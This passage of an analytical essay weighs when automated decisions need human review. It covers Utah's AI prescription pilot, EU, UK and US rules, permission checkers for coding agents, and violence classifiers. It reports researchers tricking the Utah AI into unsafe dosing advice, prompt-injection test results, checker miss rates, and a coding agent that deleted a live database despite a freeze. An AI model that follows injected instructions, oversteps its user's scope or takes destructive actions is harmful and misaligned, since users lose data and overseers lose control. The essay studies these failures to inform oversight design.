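An automatic renewal can prevent only some of those deaths. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem, a figure that includes patients who can't afford the drug. Other patients forget their tablets or stop because of side effects. About three months into the pilot, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

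The value of speed also depends on how much medicine the patient has left. Waiting a day for a doctor's approval does almost no harm to someone with two weeks of tablets, but it may do great harm to someone who ran out yesterday. The system could issue a short supply to the second patient and leave the rest of the renewal to a doctor. That would keep most of the benefit of speed and limit the harm of a mistake, as the dose limits on insulin pumps do. Utah's emergency refills already work much like this.

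Utah's officials and Doctronic also reply that the system errs on the side of caution. Doctors considered 31% of its referrals unnecessary. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as welcoming this caution in a new system and being in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more.

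Lowering the approval threshold could help patients, but it would also weaken the evidence from phase one. The system now refers doubtful cases, so the extra approvals will come from that group, and the old agreement rate won't apply to them. The reviews should start again after any substantial change.

The evidence is also limited because ordinary patients seldom try to deceive the system. Axios reports that security researchers tricked the AI behind the service into tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. The state replied on its status page that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and that fixed blocks prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. Those blocks are a stronger safeguard than the AI's responses in conversation because they do not depend on its judgment.

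### Who answers for a wrong renewal

The maker of the eye-disease program accepts liability for its errors. Doctronic's position is less clear. The company has malpractice insurance for its AI, and the agreement preserves every patient's right to sue. But when the state reviewed Doctronic's terms of service in May, it found a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also denied any doctor–patient relationship and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees, so a patient who had a serious bleed because of a $4 renewal could have claimed at most $200.

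The state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and in later slides it listed changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements. In August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that cap damages and require patients to use individual arbitration instead of a court.

The agreement also weakens accountability. It protects a doctor from state discipline for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI decided, provided the doctor did not deal with the patient directly. It also exempts the AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep a medical record and give patients access to it. Without that record, an injured patient may struggle to show what the system asked or missed.

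### What 250 clean cases can show

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be well above zero, because rare errors may not occur in so small a sample. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

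(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. When n cases produce no events, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

| Reviewed renewals without a serious error | Upper limit on the rate | Serious errors still possible per 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one, one drug class) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two, one class) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 2,250 (phase one, all nine classes) | 0.13% | 130 |
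| 11,250 (phases one and two, all nine classes) | 0.027% | 27 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But if the system makes a serious error in one renewal in 1,000, there is a 78% chance that 250 reviewed renewals will include no serious errors. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, doctors would need to review about 30,000 renewals without finding a serious error.

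The lower limit from combining the nine classes applies only to the average renewal. Blood thinners could have a much higher error rate than vitamins without changing the average much. Even a single class mixes drugs with different dangers. The 2,317 requests covered about 190 medicines, an average of about 12 each, and 12 cases without an error are compatible with an error rate above 20%.

The rule also assumes that reviewers would notice every serious error. If they catch only half, which is the most that many reviewers of automated decisions manage, 250 apparently clean cases give an upper limit of about 2.4% on the rate of serious errors. Reviewers also can't detect an error that depends on a missing blood test, however many cases they review. To find those errors, someone has to follow patients for months and check who was admitted to hospital, had a bleed or stopped the drug. The agreement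 requires Doctronic to report harm it becomes aware of, which is a weaker duty than looking for it.

The 250 cases can still reveal common faults, such as misread labels or a badly worded question, before those faults reach many people. If one renewal in 50 contains a serious error, 250 reviews will almost certainly include at least one such error. The reviews are therefore a reasonable basis for moving the safest drugs to phase two, provided that doctors check each renewal quickly enough to stop the patient from taking a wrongly renewed drug. They are not enough to show that blood thinners need no review.

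Random sampling in phase three would detect few serious errors. Suppose the system issues 10,000 renewals in a month and ten contain a serious error. A 10% sample has a 35% chance of missing all ten, and a 5% sample has a 60% chance. Doctors would find more by reviewing every renewal for a high-risk drug and every renewal for a patient who takes many medicines or has recently changed one, plus a smaller random sample to detect unexpected problems.

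### Later entrants

Utah approved another company before Doctronic's pilot had finished. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that the state has allowed Legion Health to renew some psychiatric medicines. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy quoted there, considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low-risk. She worries more about "scope creep", in which approval of one limited use quickly leads to approval of much wider ones.

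By October 2026 the pilots also included Nolla and August AI, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. The new uses include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, according to Stevens (2026) in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that the acne pilot lets an AI issue a first prescription, which Doctronic's system may not do, but that doctors must review every case.

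That review is justified even if Doctronic's renewals prove safe. A renewal continues a drug that a clinician chose and the patient has already taken, while a first prescription also requires a diagnosis and may expose an allergy nobody knew about. Clean results from one company's renewals don't count towards the 3/n limit for another company's diagnoses, so n starts at zero for each new use.

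## Where the law requires a person to decide

Utah had to suspend some of its rules before software could renew prescriptions there. Other lawmakers and regulators use different tests for when a person must take part. Some consider how much a decision affects someone or whether it goes against them, and others consider whether people can oversee the system or check its reasoning.

### Decisions with significant effects

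Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them (reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*). Automatically refusing someone's online credit application is a standard example.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions that allow a fully automated decision: the person expressly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or EU or national law authorizes it. The organization must then protect the person's rights, for example by letting them ask for human intervention. In these cases, a human review on request after the decision can replace a human decision at the start.

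Burns Media's *GDPR Article 22 automated decision making*, a working note for company lawyers, cites EU guidelines under which a token review does not count as human involvement. If any employee's signature counted, an organization could easily get around Article 22. The case is harder when one company computes a score and another acts on it.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay. A lender refused someone credit because of a SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked how the agency had calculated it, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. SCHUFA had only produced the score, and the lender had refused the credit. But a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court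 of Justice ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The court also treated Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it (Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*). That protects people like the thousands in Michigan who never challenged the computer's fraud findings. According to Michalsons, the court left a German judge to decide whether a national exemption allowed credit scoring, so the ruling did not end the practice.

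The SCHUFA test depends on how the lender behaves, which is some evidence of how good its review is. Suppose a bank's staff refuse 98 of 100 applicants with poor scores, and ten of the 100 deserved a loan. The staff corrected at most two of the score's ten mistakes. However, a high rate of agreement does not prove that the review is a formality, because the score may be very accurate. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong.

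### The British version

Article 22 still applies in the EU, but Britain has replaced its own version. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has let organizations make significant decisions by machine alone in most cases. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health records.

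For many decisions, Britain has in effect replaced prior human approval with human review afterward, on request. The duty to inform people addresses one of the failures in Michigan. But the Act does not require an organization to suspend a decision while someone contests it, and it sets no deadline for the human reviewer's answer. Ministers can add such requirements by regulation. Without them, someone who loses income immediately after an automated decision may win the challenge too late for it to help.

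Under the Act, a decision is fully automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider how far profiling determined the result. Ministers may specify what counts as meaningful, and the data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026.

The standard for the intelligence services is much lower. Their decisions do not count as entirely automated if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A process would seem to meet that standard even if nobody ever used the opportunity.

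### A duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act regulates systems it classes as high-risk, including many that assess creditworthiness or rank job applicants. Under European Commission's *Article 14*, their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
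- interpret its output correctly;
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much, which the article calls "automation bias";
- ignore, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. One employee with a stop button could oversee a program that makes thousands of decisions a day, if that level of oversight suits the risks. The employee could stop the program during a visible breakdown but would miss most individual errors.

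The reference to automation bias is welcome, but awareness is a weak remedy, as Skitka found in the flight experiments.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Michigan's phone staff would not have met the authority requirement. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies often offer an organizational chart as proof of oversight, but the chart shows only who is responsible, not whether they can do the job.

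The strictest rule in Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer catches half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 75%. They also wrongly reject 19% of the true matches if each reviewer alone rejects 10%.

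Two reviewers looking at the same pair of similar faces will often make the same mistake, so a second reviewer probably helps less than if their errors were independent. Skitka found no benefit from a second person, but her pairs worked together, while the AI Act requires separate checks. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

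None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The stated reasons for the postponement include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

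| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already in use |

A private bank that installs a scoring system in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without these duties, as long as nobody significantly changes its design.

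### Decisions against the patient

Health insurers in the United States often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, restricts how they use software for this. Under its central rule, as summarized by DLA Piper (2024), no algorithm may deny, delay or modify care based "in whole or in part" on medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must make that decision. Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* adds that insurers' software must use the patient's own clinical information, not just general data.

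The ban does not mention approvals, so an insurer can apparently let software approve a request. However, only a professional may make a "medical necessity determination", and an approval might count as one. Later versions of the bill introduced the difference between approval and denial. The original version, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1120*, required a physician to supervise software that informed decisions to "approve, modify, or deny" care.

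One supporter, quoted by the California State Senate, argued that an algorithm does not fully understand a patient's history and needs. But that is equally true when the algorithm approves care, so treating denials differently needs another justification.

There are better arguments for requiring human review of denials but not approvals. An approval usually carries out what the patient's own doctor requested, so a clinician has already judged the treatment necessary, while a denial overrules that clinician. A patient who is wrongly refused may go without care. Making every approval wait for a reviewer would delay care for people who need it. An insurer also has a reason to look for wrong approvals, because it loses money on them, whereas it saves money on wrong denials.

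Wrong approvals can still injure people, because the doctor who requests an operation may be mistaken or may earn money from performing it. Suppose software estimates a 95% chance that a treatment is necessary, and the time and delay of a physician's review count as 0.3 units of harm. If a needless knee scan does 1 unit of harm, approving it automatically has an expected harm of 0.05, so review is not worthwhile. If a needless back operation does 20 units, automatic approval has an expected harm of 1. Review would then be worthwhile even if the physician caught only half of the needless operations, since the expected harm would fall to 0.8, including the 0.3 for the review itself.

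California's distinction is therefore a sensible default for scans, routine drugs and other low-risk care, but not for dangerous treatments. Insurers would do better to add a list of treatments that a physician must always review, whatever the software recommends.

British policing law also limits automated decisions only when they adversely affect the person concerned. If a program wrongly clears a violent suspect, the limits don't apply because the decision favours the suspect, even though the suspect may go on to harm someone whose data the program never used.

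### Whether a professional can check the output

US law also has a test based on how well a clinician can examine a program's advice. Since 2016, some software that supports medical decisions has fallen outside the legal definition of a medical device, and so outside the FDA's device rules. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance revised in January, explains the four conditions. The software must:

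1. not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing;
2. work from medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result;
3. support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment;
4. let the professional review the basis for its advice independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails a condition normally becomes a device that the FDA can regulate. If clinicians can examine each recommendation, the FDA largely leaves the checking to them. If they can't, the agency may require evidence before the product goes on sale.

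Urgent advice fails the fourth condition because a clinician is unlikely to have time to examine it. The FDA also says that automation bias increases under time pressure. An alarm for sepsis or stroke therefore counts as a device, even though a person decides what to do. An ordinary warning about a drug interaction can fall outside the definition.

The 2026 revision relaxed one rule. The third condition normally requires software to offer options, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. The guidance pairs examples of such software with similar products that the agency would still regulate:

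| Software the FDA would leave alone | Similar software it would regulate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart and circulation problems | Predicts that risk for the next 24 hours | Too little time to check |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | The patient may need immediate treatment |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | The software interprets a signal |

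A single recommendation is easier to accept without thinking than a list, but adding inferior options to a list would not improve a clinician's judgment.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that FDA's approach to urgent decisions has not changed, but that the agency still has not explained when a decision is "time-critical". In March, an FDA official said that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails the test, according to the transcript of the agency's public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). A developer whose software is near the boundary may have to ask the agency.

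The treatment of urgent software fits the cost rule because thorough testing before sale does not delay the patient's care, while having a clinician study each output would.

For less urgent software, the guidance recommends telling clinicians what information the program used, how its makers tested it and which patient data are missing. Clinicians can use these details to check the program's output, but the details don't show whether they do. The guidance says some developers may need to test this with users. When asked at the briefing what such tests should look like, the official said the FDA had no specific recommendations.

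### What the rules require of a reviewer

| Rule | What it mainly protects | What it requires of human review |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A person's right not to have a machine alone decide something important | More than a token role |
| UK Act | The chance to challenge a machine's decision | Intervention on request, unless a person was meaningfully involved from the start |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Health, safety and fundamental rights | The ability to understand, override and stop the system |
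| California's SB 1120 | Access to necessary care | A qualified professional for denials, delays and changes |
| FDA guidance | The clinician's independent judgment | Enough time and information to check the advice |

These rules require conditions that make good review possible, such as competence, authority, time and information, but none requires an organization to measure what share of the machine's errors its reviewers catch. The conditions are necessary but may not be enough. The physicians in the dermatology study had competence, authority and information, yet missed most of the program's errors.

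Regulators could ask for this evidence without new legislation. British ministers can define meaningful involvement by regulation, the European Commission must issue guidelines on applying Article 14, and the FDA can already request user tests when it doubts that clinicians can check a product. Each could ask for results from reviews with planted errors. An organization that planted the errors itself could make them easy to spot, so the regulator or an independent tester would have to supply them.

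## AI agents and online platforms

An AI agent can take many more kinds of action than a defibrillator, which can only shock or wait, or Utah's software, which can only renew a prescription or refer the request to a doctor. An agent with access to a programmer's computer can edit files, run commands, send messages and change a company's live systems. Its makers cannot test every action in advance, because the agent composes new ones as it works. A person or program must therefore decide at each step what the agent may do without asking.

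That program is often another AI model, which *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) calls a permission checker. When the agent proposes an action, the checker either lets it run or blocks it and notifies the agent. The paper measures the checker's miss rate (the share of out-of-scope actions it approves) and its false-block rate (the share of authorized actions it blocks). Approval triggers the action without human review, so a miss here is what earlier sections called a false positive.

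### Approval, review and escalation

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes three common arrangements for human oversight of agents: approval before each potentially consequential action, review after the action, and escalation. Under escalation, the agent works alone until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then asks a human.

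Reviewing an action afterwards works well for draft code, which has no effect until somebody accepts it, but not for a sent e-mail, which cannot be recalled. Escalation applies the cost rule by sending only doubtful cases to a human reviewer. If the classifier misses the signal that should trigger escalation, the case goes unreviewed and nobody is alerted.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also cites two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. An agent's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how much review it will need.

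### A rule based on five properties

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a rule for deciding which actions in software security an AI system may take alone. It uses five properties of the action:

- **Consequence:** how severe the harm is if the action is wrong.
- **Reversibility:** whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it. Ghanem considers this the most important property.
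- **Time-criticality:** whether the decision must come sooner than a competent person could review it.
- **Verifiability:** whether something independent of the acting model can check the action.
- **Adversarial exposure:** whether an adversary can shape the inputs, or the action affects the AI system's own training data, thresholds or checker.

| Highest level allowed | Who does what | Conditions | Example |
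|---|---|---|---|
| L4, full autonomy | The machine acts, and people learn of it afterwards or not at all | Fast automatic undo, low consequence, a strong independent check and low adversarial exposure | Merging duplicate security alerts |
| L3, bounded autonomy | The machine acts within preset limits, and a person can halt it and audits a sample | Easy to undo or to verify, with no time for review; or all the L4 conditions except one | Blocking a suspicious source, with automatic expiry |
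| L2, approved autonomy | The machine acts once a person approves | High consequence or hard to undo, with time for informed review | Merging generated code that controls who can log in |
| L1, advisory | The machine informs, and a person decides and acts | Hard to verify, with high consequence or high adversarial exposure | Interpreting odd behaviour in a control system an attacker may have influenced |
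| Always human | A person decides | Changing the requirements, the preset limits or a model; accepting remaining risk; disabling a control; signing off an incident | Retraining an attack detector |

Below these is L0, at which a person does the work.

Under the rule, a named owner in each organization defines "high" and "low", and Ghanem reports no experiment testing the rule. Some actions meet the conditions of more than one row of the table. Because the table sets a maximum, the highest matching level presumably applies.

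Automatic defibrillators are another difficult case because their shock is urgent and irreversible. The table would allow the shock at L3 if an independent check were good enough, but Ghanem elsewhere restricts L3 to reversible actions and would deny the machine any irreversible action that cannot wait for approval. On that reading, nobody could use an automatic defibrillator. The cost rule handles this case better because it counts the harm of doing nothing. Ghanem acknowledges that physical systems would need separate treatment.

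Consequence, reversibility and urgency all matter in the use of medical devices, but people rarely try to manipulate the devices, for example by making a defibrillator misread a heartbeat. The exceptions in this record are an insulin pump with a faulty lock screen and the AI behind Utah's prescription renewals, which researchers tricked. A medical device's output is also easier to verify than an agent's action. A laboratory blood test can show whether a glucose reading was right, while the right action for an agent depends partly on what its user meant.

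### People who shape the input on purpose

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping that an agent will follow them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's permission checker switched on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic reviewer, 5.83% succeeded, though OpenAI has since updated that reviewer. With no checker, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models, so most of the resistance in this test came from the models rather than the checker.

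The rule of three doesn't apply here, although it would put the upper limit on the attack success rate at about 0.4% after 720 clean results. One reason is that the tests repeated scenarios. The rule also assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones, which is reasonable for heart rhythms but not for attackers, who look for cases the testers left out and can reuse any that work.

### One model checking another

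Two checks protect best when they fail on different cases. Ghanem writes the chance that a flaw escapes both the model that makes it and the model that checks it as

P(escape) = (average flaw rate × average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the second model tends to miss the same cases that the first tends to get wrong. Suppose an agent proposes 20 dangerous actions in every 1,000, and its checker misses 10% of the dangerous actions that testers plant. If the two fail independently, two of the 20 get through. If the checker misses 30% of the agent's own dangerous actions, six get through. Ghanem calls the ratio of the second miss rate to the first, here 3, the coincident-failure ratio. A checker built from the same model family adds nothing to verifiability unless that ratio is close to 1.

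Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that uses one Claude model to check the actions of another. An early version missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data but 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. A blind spot shared by the two models would produce such a gap, but the gap doesn't prove there is one, because the two sets contained different kinds of action. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for real actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

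Anthropic tries to keep the checker independent by showing it the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's own explanations, which might influence its decision. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

A checker can also judge a command's wording correctly and still miss what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two test tasks in which Claude Code's checker allowed exactly the command the user had requested. One command also overwrote source code, and the other deleted three database tables. Both would probably count as authorized under the definition in *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents*, which covers only the targets a command names.

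*Shall We Approve?* tested an alternative that first runs the command in an isolated copy and gives the checker a short report of what changed. The report showed the damage in both tasks, and the median decision took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report. Like the Paris defibrillators' check of a clean signal, this second check uses new information.

### What users catch at a permission prompt

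Claude Code originally asked its users before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic, they approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so to see whether people catch dangerous ones, the company had a research vendor test 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command that would not really run. The published totals imply these results:

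| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the checker caught 89.0%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with alert fatigue. Requiring approval from both the tester and the checker would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%.

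These are a developer's figures about its own product, and the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. But even if real users caught three times as many as the testers did, they would still miss more than half. In August 2026 Anthropic made the checker the default for new sessions on several of its plans, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

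Data from real use suggest the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

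People may review something larger than a single command better. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, which shows that people read the plans, although some of the rejections are surely matters of taste.

### Errors of the replacement

The early checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the checker would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so only 17% of its blocks would be correct. A bank could not freeze cards if so few of its freezes were correct, but a wrong block does little harm here because the agent is told why and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

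The early checker worked in two stages. A fast filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real dangerous ones. A slower second stage rechecked whatever the filter had flagged, which cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. That trade-off is sensible for code that people can restore, but the first stage's error rates might be better for a payment system.

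Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, later tested the checker with attacks designed to defeat it. After Anthropic made changes in response, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Clearer rules can help an automated checker catch more violations while interrupting fewer harmless actions. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested how well models judged 2,643 synthetic actions against 28 written rules. When the rules included examples of what they did and did not cover, one model's detection of violations rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of 252 harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Synthetic actions may be easier to judge than real ones, but some errors that look like poor judgment by a checker may come from badly written rules.

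### A deleted database

In 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database during a publicized trial, although its user had declared a freeze on changes. Ghanem recounts that a stored snapshot made recovery possible. The agent vendor's chief executive said the deletion "should never be possible", and the vendor separated test data from live data, improved its recovery tools and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

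The agent made changes despite an instruction not to. Each of the vendor's remedies limits the damage an agent can do when it ignores instructions or makes a mistake, much as a dose cap limits the harm a pump can do when its reading is wrong. The snapshot changed the deletion's place on the reversibility scale, from a loss the company could only compensate for to one it could repair. The deletion would have been far more serious if the agent had also been able to delete the snapshot.

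### What incident records say about human review

Allmendinger and colleagues wrote a coding scheme for determining how often a person had reviewed the harmful action in large collections of AI incidents. It separates actions that nobody could stop, actions that a person monitored, actions that a person approved one by one, and actions by people who used AI as a tool. An automatic account suspension belongs to the first group. The person harmed never counts as the reviewer.

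The paper gives no totals for these groups, so it does not show how much human review came before the harm. It studies what companies tell investors. In half of the 1,901 incidents that the researchers could match to company filings, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved, either before the incident or in its next regular filing. The comparison excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because they did not submit such filings.

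Even a full count of harmful actions wouldn't by itself show whether human review works. If people had approved 40% of those actions, review might be useless, or organizations might be reviewing their most dangerous actions. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing how many reviewed and unreviewed actions did no harm, which incident databases don't collect.

### When the classifier flags a person

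A chatbot provider can run a classifier on conversations to flag users who may be planning violence. Whether the provider may then act without human review depends on the action.

| Response | Harm if the flag is wrong | Can the provider undo it? | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one answer | The user loses an answer | Yes, at the next request | A sample afterwards |
| Suspend the account | The user loses access to work, records or a paid service | Yes, if someone answers the appeal quickly | Automatic only if short, with a person deciding on anything longer |
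| Notify the police | Officers may question, search or arrest an innocent person, and private conversations leave the provider | Hardly, once officers act | Approval by a trained person |

Under Ghanem's rule, refusals and short suspensions could run at L3 when the provider has to act at once. A police report is hard to undo and verify, so it can run at L2 at most.

The attack at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 made this a public question. Eight victims died, five of them pupils at the local secondary school (The Canadian Press, *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats*, 2026). *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) describes conversations the attacker allegedly had with OpenAI's chatbot. The Canadian Press notes that the original report does not disclose its sources, so its details remain allegations. Canada's government said they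 raise "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026).

MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) refers to the attacker avoiding "another account ban", which implies that an earlier ban had not ended the attacker's access. A suspension prevents little if the person can come back, and the provider may no longer be able to see what that person does next. Suspending an account also cannot replace a decision about whether to warn anyone.

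Joveski (2026) reports in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* that the alleged conversations took place in the months before the attack. If so, a trained reviewer would have had time to read them. The case does not show that a classifier should call the police by itself, because nobody can tell from one attack how many people write similar things and never hurt anyone.

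Suppose a provider has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack, and its classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It flags 90 of the planners and about 100,000 other people, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 is correct. Assume that a wrongful police report does 1 unit of harm and a missed attack does 1,000. Each review counts as 0.05 units of harm, and the delay it causes counts as 10 if the threat is real. The reviewer dismisses 20% of real threats and reports 1% of false alarms to the police.

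| Response to each flag | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Report automatically | 1.0 |
| Ignore | 0.9 |
| Send to the reviewer | 0.25 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why human review can be worthwhile here even though it is far from perfect. The police would receive about 1,070 reports instead of 100,000. About 14 innocent people would still be reported for every real planner, so officers would need to treat a report as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

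Human review could delay a call to the police when an attack is minutes away. A provider can reduce this delay by keeping reviewers on duty at all hours. An automatic call would be faster, but it would invite abuse, since someone could write threats in another person's name to send armed officers to that person's home.

### How far the medical comparison goes

Wearable defibrillators and violence classifiers both look for rare events, so even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Limits on the automated action help with any machine. In both fields, a software fault can also reach every user at once.

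The reason for skipping human review is usually different for AI agents than for defibrillators. A defibrillator acts alone because the patient would die during the wait. Most coding tasks can wait a minute, and the argument for letting an agent proceed is that its users approve nearly everything anyway. In the cost rule, the argument for defibrillators depends on D, the harm of delay, and the argument for agents depends on E, the harm from the reviewer's errors. An organization can reduce E by asking people fewer and better questions, but training doctors would not get them to the patient in time for the shock.

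The two fields also differ in who bears the mistakes. A wrong shock hurts the patient the device is meant to protect, who usually agreed to have it. A wrong police report hurts one person to protect others, and a missed threat can kill people who never used the product. Neither the person reported nor the people killed chose the threshold, so a provider cannot justify it by its customers' consent, as a device maker partly can.
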